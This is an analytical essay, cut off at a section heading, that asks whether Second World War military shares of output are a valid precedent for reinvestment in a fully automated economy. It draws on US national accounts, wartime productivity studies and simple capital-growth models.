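# Why wartime shares of output may mislead as a precedent for reinvestment in a self-expanding automated economy

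## The wartime precedent and the inference drawn from it

During the Second World War, most of the great powers put between two fifths and three quarters of their output into the war effort. In a self-expanding automated economy, which is so far hypothetical, machines would do all the work, including building more machines. Its growth rate would depend largely on how much of its output went into robots, computers, power plants and factories rather than consumer goods. The war is the best-known case of modern societies diverting about half their output from ordinary life within a few years, so it is a natural place to look for evidence that an automated economy could do the same, though it is less clear exactly what the war is evidence of.

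### What a country does with its output

National output is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. The usual measure is gross domestic product, or GDP. Economists sort it by final use into four parts:

output = household consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Household consumption includes food, rent and haircuts. Investment is spending on things that yield something in later years: machines, factories, power lines, new housing. Gross investment counts all of it, while net investment leaves out the part that replaces what has worn out. Government purchases range from teachers' pay to warships. Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other three parts of the sum include goods made abroad. In the present AI boom, for example, American companies are spending heavily on data centres, but *Artificial Intelligence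 and the US Economy* (2026) puts the net contribution to US growth well below the headline investment figures, because so much of the hardware is imported.

Imports also let a single country use more than it produces for a while, but the world as a whole cannot. To reinvest more, the world must consume less or produce more.

The war share is the fraction of a year's national output spent on the military, and nearly all of it is recorded in the national accounts as government purchases. The reinvestment share is the fraction of output that adds to productive capital. It is recorded as investment, or as government purchases when the state builds the capital. The two shares are comparable because both compete with household consumption.

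Gross private investment is about 18 per cent of US GDP today, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, a technical post on how an automated economy might get started. About 13 per cent of GDP goes to physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing, and part of that only replaces what wears out. A reinvestment share near one half would therefore be far higher than today's.

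### Why an automated economy might reinvest so much

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that the share of output reinvested is low now because more factories are of little use without workers to staff them. So people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Machines that could do all the work would remove this obstacle, since the economy could then manufacture its own workers. Binder calculates that such an economy, using American production methods of 2017, could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested everything.

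An economy growing that fast would produce mostly machinery, metals, energy and construction, and most of its robots would be factory arms, excavators and cranes. Its growth would depend little on whether machines can also replace lawyers or babysitters. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a route to such an economy in three stages: first AI systems direct human labourers, then robots replace the labourers in fully autonomous factories, and later very small machines take over production. The wartime comparison matters most for the second stage, when the economy can turn output into more capacity without more people.

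### How much the powers spent on the war

The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) tabulated military outlays as a percentage of national income for six great powers in *The economics of World War II*. The United States spent 42 per cent in both 1943 and 1944. Over the same two years, Britain went from 55 to 53 per cent, the Soviet Union from 61 to 53, and Japan from 43 to 76. Germany spent 70 per cent in 1943 and probably three quarters in 1944. Italy never spent more than 23 per cent, and was at 21 in 1943, the year it surrendered.

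These percentages are not all calculated on the same basis, so gaps of a few points between countries mean little. The British figure is a share of net national expenditure and the American one a share of gross national product. The Soviet figure uses prewar prices, because weapons became so much cheaper relative to food during the war that a share at current prices would badly understate the burden. The German and Japanese peaks are also somewhat doubtful precedents, since both economies collapsed soon afterwards. A cautious reading is that large economies sustained shares of 40 to 60 per cent for two or three years and survived, though the Soviet Union did so with Allied aid.

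The shift was fast. Harrison puts the largest two-year rise at 31 or 32 percentage points of output for the United States, 38 for Britain and 44 for the Soviet Union.

A high share did not mean the same sacrifice everywhere. US output grew by more than a third between 1941 and 1944 in Harrison's series. Rough arithmetic on his figures suggests that non-war output fell by only 10 to 15 per cent. The same arithmetic gives a fall of about a third for Britain between 1939 and 1943, before counting imports, and of more than two thirds for the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942, though by then Germany occupied much of the country. AI writers usually have the American share in mind, but of the three countries, the United States was where civilians gave up the least.

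There are few similar cases. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, describe the era of total war from 1914 to 1945 as apparently unique. They write that the main combatants devoted more than half of national income to the war effort, which slightly overstates the US share. Before this era, they argue, most people were too poor for governments to tax so heavily, and too much labour was needed to grow food.

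### What writers on AI use the war for

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose picture of an automated economy has influenced much later writing, cited the wartime precedent in June 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The interviewer had asked whether existing robots were good enough for AI systems to do much physical work with them. Shulman replied that there are also very few of them. The world makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, compared with more than 60 million cars. He said one remedy would be to convert car plants, as American civilian industry converted to military production over several years of the war. He estimated that if the car industry produced the same mass of robots as it now does of cars, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

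In the same passage, Shulman puts the car industry at two or three per cent of the economy, and his wartime example is about converting that industry. A little later he imagines robot production at ten times the scale of today's car industry, which he puts at about a third of the present economy. That begins to resemble a wartime share, but he doesn't use the war to justify it. He expects total output to be far larger by then, so the same production would be a smaller fraction of it. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he responded to the objection that construction could hardly speed up a hundredfold by citing Dubai, Chinese cities and the profits open to any government that permits building.

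In January 2025 Benjamin Todd used the war in the same way in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If factories could convert half of that mass into humanoid robots weighing about 80 kilograms each, they would produce somewhat under a billion robots a year. Todd thinks this could happen in under five years, because car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". Without converted factories, production that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually would take 17 years to reach a billion. The wartime precedent is therefore his reason for preferring five years to 17. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) took up his estimate, with the same comparison of robot and car weights.

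The most careful use of the wartime precedent comes from the research group Epoch AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a sudden shock to demand forced factories to make much more of a complicated product. For each case, it estimates the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

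| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

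Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber and drones. Rubber is an odd case because the industry started from almost nothing and still needed four years. Applied to robots, the range implies that output of established types, such as robotic arms, could double every 10 to 16 months. Denain and Rivière warn that wartime governments had the authority to redirect entire industries, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots.

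Todd's path from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years requires production to grow tenfold every year, and nothing in Denain and Rivière's table comes close, not even rubber. When they look at factories and components instead of historical cases, they find 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, supposing that demand surges at the end of 2027. That is three years of growth rather than five, but it is still far short of a billion. The war supports fast conversion, but not obviously conversion as fast as Todd's.

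### Speed of conversion and share of output

All three arguments concern how quickly existing factories can switch to a new product and how quickly output of that product can then rise. The claim that a society can divert half of its output concerns the share diverted, and neither claim implies the other. A country could convert every car plant to making robots and shift only two or three per cent of national output. It could also invest a large share of output for decades without any industry growing unusually fast.

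The American war share of output was 42 per cent in both 1943 and 1944, but the mix of weapons changed. According to Harrison's production figures, US factories built about 38,500 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943 and 20,500 in 1944, a fall of nearly half, while output of combat aircraft rose from 54,100 to 74,100.

How fast factories can be converted affects how much a society gains from reinvestment, because money set aside for growth is of little use if the factories make the wrong things. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* simulates growth starting from today's American economy and finds that saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings no faster growth, because the industries that make machines and power plants cannot expand any quicker. Slow conversion therefore limits what reinvestment can achieve early on, but this does not show whether people would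 agree to the reinvestment.

Explicit uses of the war share are harder to find, and those that exist mostly serve another purpose:

- An investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, sets American spending on AI infrastructure, at 1.6 per cent of GDP, beside 37.8 per cent for the war in 1944. The war is a yardstick there, and the point is how small the AI figure still looks.
- Epsilon Theory's *World War AI* (2025) says that the AI build-out will take a percentage of GDP matched only once before. This is a comparison of shares, but the author means it as a warning about what mobilisation does to ordinary people.
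- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists wartime borrowing of 60 to 100 per cent of GDP among the precedents for AI investment. The investment in question is about 3 per cent of GDP a year, so the precedent has far less to carry.

*The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* comes closest to a claim about half of output. It describes saving rates of 40 to 50 per cent in the first years of an automated economy as "high but not crazy", and says that a military build-up or a race between great powers would push saving very high, because whoever reinvests more soon outgrows the others. Binder's essay likewise expects the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, and neither argument relies on the precedent of the 1940s.

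Readers can easily infer from this literature that an automated economy could reinvest as large a share of its output as wartime economies devoted to war, but none of these writers defends that claim at length.

### The inference in its strongest form

1. Between 1942 and 1944 several large economies devoted 40 to 60 per cent of their output to the war for two years or more without breaking down.
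2. They reached those shares from much lower ones within two or three years, so peacetime habits of consumption and saving are a poor guide to what a society can do.
3. Nothing about weapons as such made this possible. A society that can give up half its output for tanks can give up half its output for machine tools and power plants.
4. Richer societies can spare more. An automated economy would be at least as rich as those of the 1940s, so basic needs would take a smaller part of its output.
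5. Those who control an automated economy would have a motive to reinvest that is as strong as the wartime motive to fight, whether it comes from profit, from rivalry or from fear.
6. The effort would not have to last much longer than the war did, because an economy that doubles every year or two soon has plenty for both growth and consumption.
7. Therefore a self-expanding automated economy could reinvest about half of its output, and perhaps more.

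The historical claims at the start are sound as long as they don't rely on the German and Japanese peaks. The claim about wealth also has decent support. Broadberry and Harrison find that rich countries mobilised out of proportion to their size in both world wars, while poor ones tended to collapse, with the Soviet Union after 1941 as the major exception. But showing what countries could do when fighting for survival does not show that rich countries choose to give up half their output when their survival is not at stake, and American investment today suggests that they don't.

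The remaining claims are that the use of the output does not matter, that the motive would be as strong, and that the effort could be short. The war economies differed from an automated one in four ways that bear on these claims. Fighting used up most of what the war economies made, whereas robots and factories keep producing. The war effort was temporary, and people expected it to end. A threat to national survival made the sacrifice legitimate. States also compelled it through taxes, rationing and control over industry. The question for each difference is whether it makes high reinvestment harder or easier than high military spending was during the war, and by how much.

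## What war spending was and what capital it left behind

War spending peaked at 42 per cent of American output, but much of it did not come from lower consumption. Part of it replaced investment, and a large part was output added since 1940. The national accounts can be used to separate these sources roughly and to help test the objection that war output was simply destroyed.

### Where the war share came from

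The table uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*, part of the official US national accounts. The net exports share is 100 percent minus the other three shares.

| Percentage of GDP | 1940 | 1944 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 69.3 | 48.4 | −20.9 |
| Gross private investment | 14.2 | 4.1 | −10.1 |
| Government purchases | 15.1 | 48.4 | +33.3 |
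| Net exports | 1.4 | −0.9 | −2.3 |

Government purchases cover more than the military, which is one reason the 1944 figure is higher than Harrison's war share. Almost all of the increase was military. Of the 33 percentage points that the government gained, 21 came from households, 2 from foreign trade and 10, nearly a third, from private investment.

Unlike a wartime government, a society that wants to reinvest half its output cannot make room for the increase by cutting investment, so most of it has to come from consumption. In 2024 American households consumed 67.9 per cent of GDP, close to the 1940 figure. Private investment took 18.0 per cent and, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, government purchases took 17.2. (These add up to more than 100 because the country imports more than it exports.) If private investment rose to 50 per cent while government purchases and the trade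 deficit kept their shares, household consumption would have to fall to about 36 per cent of GDP. That drop of 32 points would be one and a half times the wartime drop.

If American households returned to the consumption share of 1944, private investment could rise to about 37 per cent of GDP, before subtracting depreciation. That is twice today's level but well short of half of GDP. Cuts in other government purchases could add some percentage points, and an automated economy might start from a different mix of spending.

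### The collapse of private investment

Private investment fell even further in the middle of the war than the table suggests. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, it went from 15.0 per cent of GDP in 1941 to 3.6 per cent in 1943. Adjusted for inflation, the amount invested fell by 65 per cent over those two years, according to the Bureau's *Real gross private domestic investment*, so GDP growth alone does not explain the falling share.

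Part of this loss was in new housing and inventories (the stocks of goods that firms hold), which count as private investment along with factories and machines. According to DBnomics' *Table 1.1.5. Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of the official table, spending on new housing fell from 3.6 billion dollars in 1940 to 1.5 billion in 1944, and inventories went from growing by 2.4 billion a year to shrinking by 0.9 billion. Business spending on structures and equipment was almost the same in both years, at 8.5 and 8.6 billion.

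In dollars, the whole decline in private investment between 1940 and 1944 came from housing and inventories. Business investment still fell from 8.3 to 3.8 per cent of GDP, and because prices across the economy rose by about 23 per cent over the four years, the same number of dollars bought less. A country can neglect housing and inventories for a few years without producing fewer weapons. A long reinvestment drive could perhaps economise on housing too, but it could not keep drawing down inventories, because they would soon run out.

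These figures also leave out a large amount of industrial investment, because during the war the government paid for most new factories itself.

### How much of the output was new

US output grew 77 per cent between 1940 and 1944, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*. This increase made up 43 per cent of 1944 output, nearly enough to cover all government purchases that year, which were 48 per cent of output.

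The government took almost all of the increase in output between 1940 and 1944, since total private use hardly changed. In the Bureau's *Real personal consumption expenditures*, household consumption was about 10 per cent higher in 1944 than in 1940, while private investment was 49 per cent lower. Consumption was five times as large as investment in 1940, so the two changes almost cancelled, each equal to about 7 per cent of 1940 output.

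This looks milder than the 10 to 15 per cent fall in non-war output that Harrison's series implies. Much of the difference arises because his comparison starts in 1941, when output was already 18 per cent higher than in 1940 and Americans were buying cars and refrigerators again. From 1941 to 1944, household consumption rose by only 3 per cent, while private investment fell by almost 60 per cent.

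The extra output came largely from people who had been out of work or working fewer hours. Unemployment fell from 14.6 per cent of the civilian labour force in 1940, by the usual measure, which counts people on government relief work as unemployed, to 1.2 per cent in 1944. Over the same years the average working week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours to 45, and the proportion of people aged 14 and over in civilian employment rose from 48 to 58 per cent, even though millions of men had left for the armed forces. The United States had this reserve of labour because it entered the war after a decade of high unemployment. An automated economy would have no comparable reserve unless it had deliberately built machines and left them switched off, so its extra output would have to come from new machines.

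### The war share and the sacrifice

The fall in consumption's share of output is a better measure of what households gave up than the war share, which includes resources that came from investment and from abroad. It measures how much more of current output households went without, whatever the reason, and they would have to make the same sacrifice under a high reinvestment share. In the United States, consumption's share fell by 21 percentage points, half the war share.

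If households had kept their 1940 share of output, which had since grown much larger, they could have bought over 40 per cent more in 1944 than they did. On the official figures, they went without this increase but did not become poorer. People probably find it easier to give up a rise they have never enjoyed than a third of what they already have, as the British came closer to doing.

The official figures overstate wartime consumption. Price controls held down the recorded prices of goods whose quality was falling, and some goods were available only on the black market at higher prices. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later built a price index that allows for part of this. By their index, consumption per person in 1944 was about 2 per cent lower than in 1940 and 6 per cent lower than in 1941. Consumption figures also leave out the longer hours, the night shifts, and the crowded lodgings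 of people who had moved to work in a shipyard. The burden on civilians was heavier than a 10 per cent rise in consumption suggests, but it still looks far smaller than a war share of 42 per cent would imply.

### Valuing output at controlled prices

A more radical objection is that wartime prices are a poor basis for measuring total output. National accountants add bombers to bread by multiplying each quantity by its price. This makes some sense in peacetime, because prices partly reflect what buyers are willing to give up for a product. During the war, however, the government was the only buyer of bombers, controlled most other prices, and banned some civilian goods altogether. Many of the weapons had not existed in 1940, so they had no earlier prices for comparison. A growth figure of 77 per cent therefore depends heavily on what statisticians assume a bomber is worth.

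The measured growth rate of wartime output depends on the relative value given to weapons and food, and the accounts contain signs of this problem. Consumer spending in current dollars, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, rose by 52 per cent between 1940 and 1944. Since the volume rose by only 10 per cent, consumer prices must have risen by about 38 per cent. The same calculation for the whole economy gives a price rise of 23 per cent, so the prices of everything other than consumer goods, which by 1944 mostly meant war goods, must have risen much less.

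Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national income accounting, published revised estimates in the early 1950s that corrected for the overpricing of some munitions and left out the pay and subsistence of soldiers. They show American output growing by about a quarter between 1940 and 1944. Official real GDP fell by 12 per cent between 1945 and 1946, which would be one of the worst slumps in American history, whereas Kuznets's estimate rose by 8 per cent. His estimate fits better with what civilians experienced, since household consumption rose by 12 per cent that year and the volume of private investment more than doubled.

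This is a strong objection to any claim that the war made Americans prosperous. It also weakens the claim that new output covered nearly the entire cost of the war, which depends on one way of valuing weapons. It weakens much less the claim that the country diverted around two fifths of its resources, because a count of workers, which needs no prices, gives about the same share. The share of the labour force that served in the armed forces, worked for them as civilians, or worked in defence industries rose from 1.8 per cent in the 1940 fiscal year to 40.3 per cent in 1944.

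### Pay, weapons and buildings

The share of war spending that left something behind differed greatly between spending on soldiers' pay and supplies, on weapons, and on buildings. The most convenient year for separating these categories is 1943. All levels of government together bought $98.0 billion of goods and services that year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment*.

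The largest part of war spending was what statisticians call government consumption, spending on wages, food, fuel, ammunition and other things that do not last. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures* puts it at 58.1 billion dollars in 1943, up from 11.1 billion in 1940. That increase accounts for 57 per cent of the rise in government purchases over those three years. A little of the 1943 figure is an allowance for wear on weapons and buildings, and some of it paid for teachers and policemen, but most of the increase was the cost of keeping millions of people in uniform. The word "destroyed" is fair enough for this spending, because whatever the soldiers' service achieved, it left nothing that could be used to produce goods in 1946.

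Weapons made up another 38 per cent of the rise. American statisticians now class long-lasting military equipment as investment, which can make the war look like an investment boom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross government fixed investment* shows defence investment rising from 0.8 billion dollars in 1940 to 36.8 billion in 1944. Private and defence investment together rose from 15 per cent of GDP to more than 20. But the Bureau's *Government Gross Investment* shows that 33.0 billion of the 1944 defence total went on equipment, which was mostly things like aircraft, warships and tanks.

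Much of this equipment survived the war. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net government investment* records about 110 billion dollars of additions to the stock of defence capital between 1941 and 1945, after wear and at the prices of the time. Over the next five years the stock shrank by only 23 billion. Statisticians estimate wear from assumed lifetimes rather than by counting surviving equipment, but the figures do show that official accounting treats a large part of the wartime stock as outlasting the fighting.

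Most weapons would have added little to later production even if they had all survived the war, because they could not be used to make other things. An undamaged tank could not make shoes or steel. The same was true of the large arsenals built in peacetime during the Cold War. Some military goods did have a second use. American yards launched about 5,400 cargo ships and transports between mid-1940 and mid-1945, and a cargo ship can carry wheat as well as shells. Trucks and transport aircraft could also be put to civilian use.

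Defence investment other than equipment went into buildings and smaller items such as research. It came to 10.6 billion dollars in 1942, then fell to 6.5 billion in 1943 and 3.8 billion in 1944. This order makes sense because factories have to be built before they can produce bombers. From 1941 to 1945 this spending totalled about 28 billion dollars, or 7 per cent of everything the government bought and 3 per cent of GDP.

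The 28 billion includes airfields, barracks and bases, which civilians could use only in part after the war. It may also leave out some productive capital, because some machine tools in government-owned factories probably fall under equipment. Either way, only a small part of the war effort went into things that could produce other things, whereas building such things would be the main purpose of spending in an economy that reinvested half its output.

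### The factories that the government paid for

Although this plant cost little compared with the war as a whole, it was a large investment by ordinary industrial standards. Between the middle of 1940 and the middle of 1945, the government financed about two thirds of all investment in manufacturing plant and equipment. It typically owned the factories, and private companies ran them. Most of the remaining third came from companies that received tax concessions for expanding war production.

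The wartime collapse of private investment gives too bleak a picture of investment in industry, because it excludes government spending on manufacturing plant, which was twice what companies spent. Robert J. Gordon pointed out in a 1969 article, *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid*, that official figures for the private capital stock had left out plant that the government paid for and private firms operated. Anyone who used those figures would underestimate the capital that American industry used to produce its postwar output, and would give too much credit to rising productivity.

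War plants differed in how useful they were for civilian production. A general-purpose machine shop could switch to making tractors, while a plant for loading shells had few other uses. Records of wartime purchases do not separate the two kinds precisely, so estimates of the capital the war left behind vary widely. Deducting all military spending from national output treats every war plant as worthless, which is clearly wrong because companies used some of them for civilian production for years. Counting all military buildings and durable equipment as capital, as official accounts now do, overstates how much useful capital the war left.

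The best evidence that some war plants had lasting effects comes from Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum, who compared counties that received a large government-financed factory with similar counties that did not. Planners had placed these factories outside the main industrial cities, partly for fear of attack. The plants brought well-paid manufacturing jobs that persisted for decades after the war. Men born in those counties before the war had annual earnings about 2.5 per cent higher as adults, or some 1,200 dollars at 2020 prices, and the gains were larger for those from poorer families.

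This makes it unlikely that war plants were scrap by 1946, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole gained. Some of the jobs might otherwise have gone to other counties, and comparing counties doesn't measure the total increase in employment. The evidence also doesn't show that building for war was a good way to get productive factories. A government that wanted jobs in rural counties could presumably have used the same steel and labour to build plants for civilian goods from the beginning.

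### What manufacturers learned from the war

Besides factories and machines, war spending may have left behind capital in the form of knowledge, if American companies learned to produce more cheaply during the war. Economists have often argued that it did. Their usual examples are ships and aircraft, where the labour needed for each unit fell steeply as yards and plants gained experience.

Alexander Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that these famous cases do not represent American manufacturing. He looks at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In his calculation labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3:

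productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field compares 1941, just before full mobilisation, with 1948, when industry had returned to civilian production and employment was high. Between those years manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 and capital by 3.90. By the formula, productivity fell by 0.55 per cent a year. It had grown by 3.25 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, despite the Depression, and it grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year after 1949.

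At 3.90 per cent a year, the American manufacturing capital stock would have grown by about 30 per cent between 1941 and 1948, though some of that growth came from ordinary investment in the postwar boom. Output grew by only about 15 per cent, so by this rough estimate output per unit of capital fell by about an eighth.

Field's explanation is that the mix of products and the relative scarcity of materials were peculiar to the war. Most of the production lines that had become so efficient closed when Japan surrendered. Builders who could not get structural steel had learned to support factory roofs with wood, but had little need to do so once steel was plentiful again. Car makers, meanwhile, lost years of experience in making cars. Productivity in the private economy outside farming did rise by 1.29 per cent a year, but mainly because of gains in railways, utilities, and wholesale and retail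 trade. These industries had been short of capital during the war, whereas the government had given manufacturing plenty.

The productivity figures alone are not enough to support his conclusion that the war almost certainly reduced America's productive potential, though he also counts the loss of human capital, including about 405,000 American dead. The figures compare one country before and after the war, with no control case, and productivity growth in manufacturing had already slowed between the 1920s and the 1930s. Still, anyone who believes that wartime production made American factories permanently more efficient has to explain why the national figures for 1948 show no sign of it.

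Evidence from individual plants points to a different conclusion. *Learning by Necessity* (Ethan Ilzetzki, 2023) examines whether large orders made aircraft plants more productive. It uses monthly records from 61 plants, covering 204 combinations of a plant and an aircraft model. The records include the hours of labour that went into the last plane delivered each month, which avoids many of the problems with wartime prices. But officials tended to place orders with plants they expected to do well, so efficiency could be the cause of large orders as well as their effect.

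To get round this, Ilzetzki used the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants as an indicator of demand for each production line. The armed forces' choice between bombers and fighters depended on the course of the war, and hardly at all on how well a particular factory was doing. He found that an extra 1 per cent of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 per cent in the average plant. In plants that were already using their workers and machines intensively, productivity growth over the following year was 60 to 100 per cent higher than elsewhere.

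He calls this learning by necessity, to distinguish it from learning that comes automatically with experience. Managers with no spare capacity had the most to gain from better methods. His evidence suggests that they were more likely to switch from building planes almost by hand to using production lines, that they sent more work out to subcontractors, and that they were better at holding down absenteeism. In the decade after the war, plants that had produced a great deal took out more patents, but only if they had been working near capacity.

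Field and Ilzetzki disagree less than they seem to. Field accepts that productivity in munitions rose during the war, but he asks how much this helped manufacturing as a whole in 1948. A company that has learned to make a bomber in half the time gains little from it once nobody orders bombers. The patents suggest that some gains carried over, but if so, they were too small, or limited to too few industries, to show up in the national figures.

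Ilzetzki's finding is encouraging for a self-expanding economy, since a shortage of robots would put robot makers under the same kind of pressure. The main reason for Field's disappointing result would largely disappear, because an economy that makes robots in order to make more robots would still need robots the next year. But the example of the wooden roof supports is less reassuring. A very fast build-out would run into shortages of its own, and some of the factories and methods designed around those shortages would lose their value when the shortages ended.

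Wartime research kept its value longer than most of the weapons did. In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced inventions that came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed American civilian scientists towards military problems such as radar. They compared places and fields of technology that received more of the agency's money with those that received less. Patenting grew faster where more of the money had gone, and the effect persisted until at least the 1970s, along with more high-technology firms and jobs. The agency spent roughly half a billion dollars, less than the government spent on the war in three average weeks of 1944, so its success is very weak evidence about the return on the rest of war spending.

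### How far "destroyed" is right

Over the whole war, about nine tenths of American war spending left no capital that could produce civilian goods. This rough estimate counts as productive the 7 per cent of government purchases that went into buildings, research and the like, plus a few points for machine tools, ships and trucks. Most of the war spending can fairly be called "destroyed" in the sense that it added nothing to later output.

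Soldiers used up food and fuel, and the enemy sank ships and shot down planes, but a great many weapons outlived the war and were of no use for production. Some war spending did have lasting economic value. The government built factories that provided work for decades, and it paid for research whose effects lasted at least as long. This spending most resembled reinvestment, but it took up only a few per cent of American output. The much larger share spent on the war as a whole is evidence that a society could do without the goods it gave up, but not that anyone could have found productive uses for half of national output that quickly. The fall in output per unit of manufacturing capital is a reason to doubt that anyone could have.

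## How reinvested output compounds

About nine tenths of American war spending added nothing to later output. Reinvestment raises later output, and a society can reinvest the extra output too. In a fully automated economy, this compounding could make a high reinvestment share much easier to reach than a high share of output devoted to war, because growth could supply most of the increase and households could keep what they already consume.

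### The simplest model

Suppose that an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or use as a machine, and that machines do all the work. Let K be the stock of machines and Y the output per year. The net output-capital ratio, A, is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year after replacing what has worn out. Then

Y = A × K

If a share s of output goes into new machines, capital grows by s × Y a year. Output is proportional to capital, so both grow at the same rate:

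growth rate = s × A

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.6, an economy that reinvests all its output grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. New machines immediately start building more machines, so output rises by 82 per cent in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. An economy that reinvests half its output doubles in 2.3 years, and one that reinvests a fifth doubles in 5.8 years.

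An economy that consumes nothing grows at its maximum self-reproduction rate. Economists also call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many products. In the one-product model, this rate is A.

Weapons use output that could have gone into machines, and they add nothing to K. Two automated economies could each produce 100 units a year, with A at 0.6, and hold consumption at 58 units a year. If one spends the remaining 42 on weapons each year, it will still produce 100 units a year after two years. If the other invests the 42 in machines, along with all the extra output those machines produce, it will produce 197 units a year by then. It could then raise consumption to 100 and still reinvest almost half of its output.

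### Why ordinary economies cannot grow this way

The United States could not have doubled its output in two years even if it had built nothing but machine tools in 1943, because it would have run out of people to operate them. A common approximation for an ordinary economy is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where L is the amount of labour. Doubling K while L stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent, so output per unit of capital falls by 37 per cent. Wear doubles along with the capital stock, however, and replacement takes up more and more of investment until nothing remains for growth. In this model, a country that permanently doubles its investment share ends up producing 41 per cent more than it otherwise would, but after that it grows no faster than before.

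Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it slowed growth in the Soviet Union after decades of heavy investment. Real firms are probably even less flexible than the formula implies. Most estimates find that they do not easily substitute machines for workers, as Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* According to Trammell and Korinek, sustained growth has therefore required technology that makes each worker more productive, and this technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year in rich countries.

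Full automation would remove the limit, because doubling the capital stock would also double the machine workforce, and so double output. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect the same change to affect inequality. They argue that inequality caused by accumulating capital has tended to correct itself until now, and that advanced robotics and AI would probably end that.

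Output is proportional to capital only if no other input is fixed, and land and minerals could well be. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of income in an automated economy went to land and the rest to capital, doubling capital would raise output by 93 per cent. Even after ten doublings, output per unit of capital would have fallen by only 29 per cent. This assumes that more machines can partly make up for a shortage of land. If they cannot, land will eventually stop growth. That limit seems far off, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

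### Growing while consumption stays the same

An automated economy would not have to start by reinvesting half its output. It could keep consumption at its initial level, C, and reinvest everything above that. Each reinvested unit would yield A more units a year, all of which would go into further machines, so the reinvested amount would grow at rate A. If output starts at Y0, then after t years it is

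Y(t) = C + (Y0 − C) × e^(At)

Suppose that output starts at 100 units, that people consume 80 of them, and that A is 0.6:

| Years | Output | Consumption | Reinvested | Reinvestment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2.3 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 4.6 | 400 | 80 | 320 | 80% |
| 6.0 | 800 | 80 | 720 | 90% |

The reinvestment share passes half in less time than the United States took to get from Pearl Harbor to D-Day. Total consumption never falls, so if people divide it in the same proportions as before, nobody consumes less. New output also covered much of the cost of the American war effort, but it depended on a reserve of unemployed workers that ran out, whereas reinvestment adds more output every year.

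Households still give something up, because they could have consumed more from the beginning. If they reinvested a steady 20 per cent of output, their consumption would grow at 12 per cent a year. If they instead hold consumption constant for 2.3 years and reinvest half of output from then on, their consumption overtakes the steady path 3.9 years from the start and is three times as high as on that path after ten years.

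The value of A matters much more than the starting share. The table gives the number of years until reinvestment reaches half of output, if consumption stays constant.

| A | Starting from 20% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 59 |

With A at 0.6, a society that starts from 5 per cent instead of 20 is delayed by less than three years. With A at 0.05, which is closer to an ordinary return on investment, even the society that starts from 20 per cent has to wait 28 years. Holding consumption constant for that long would require restraint for far longer than the war did.

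The weak point of this example is its assumption that household consumption does not grow. If A is 0.6 and consumption grows by 5 per cent a year, the reinvested share of output takes 3.2 years to rise from 20 per cent to half. If consumption grows by 10 per cent, the share takes 5.5 years. If it grows by 12 per cent, the share never rises, because the economy also starts out growing at 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. For a society that starts by reinvesting 5 per cent, consumption growth of only 3 per cent a year is enough to keep the share from rising. So even a very productive automated economy reaches a high share only if people let consumption lag behind output for a few years. How willing they would be to do so depends on their patience, which the Ramsey saving rule takes into account.

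### Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate

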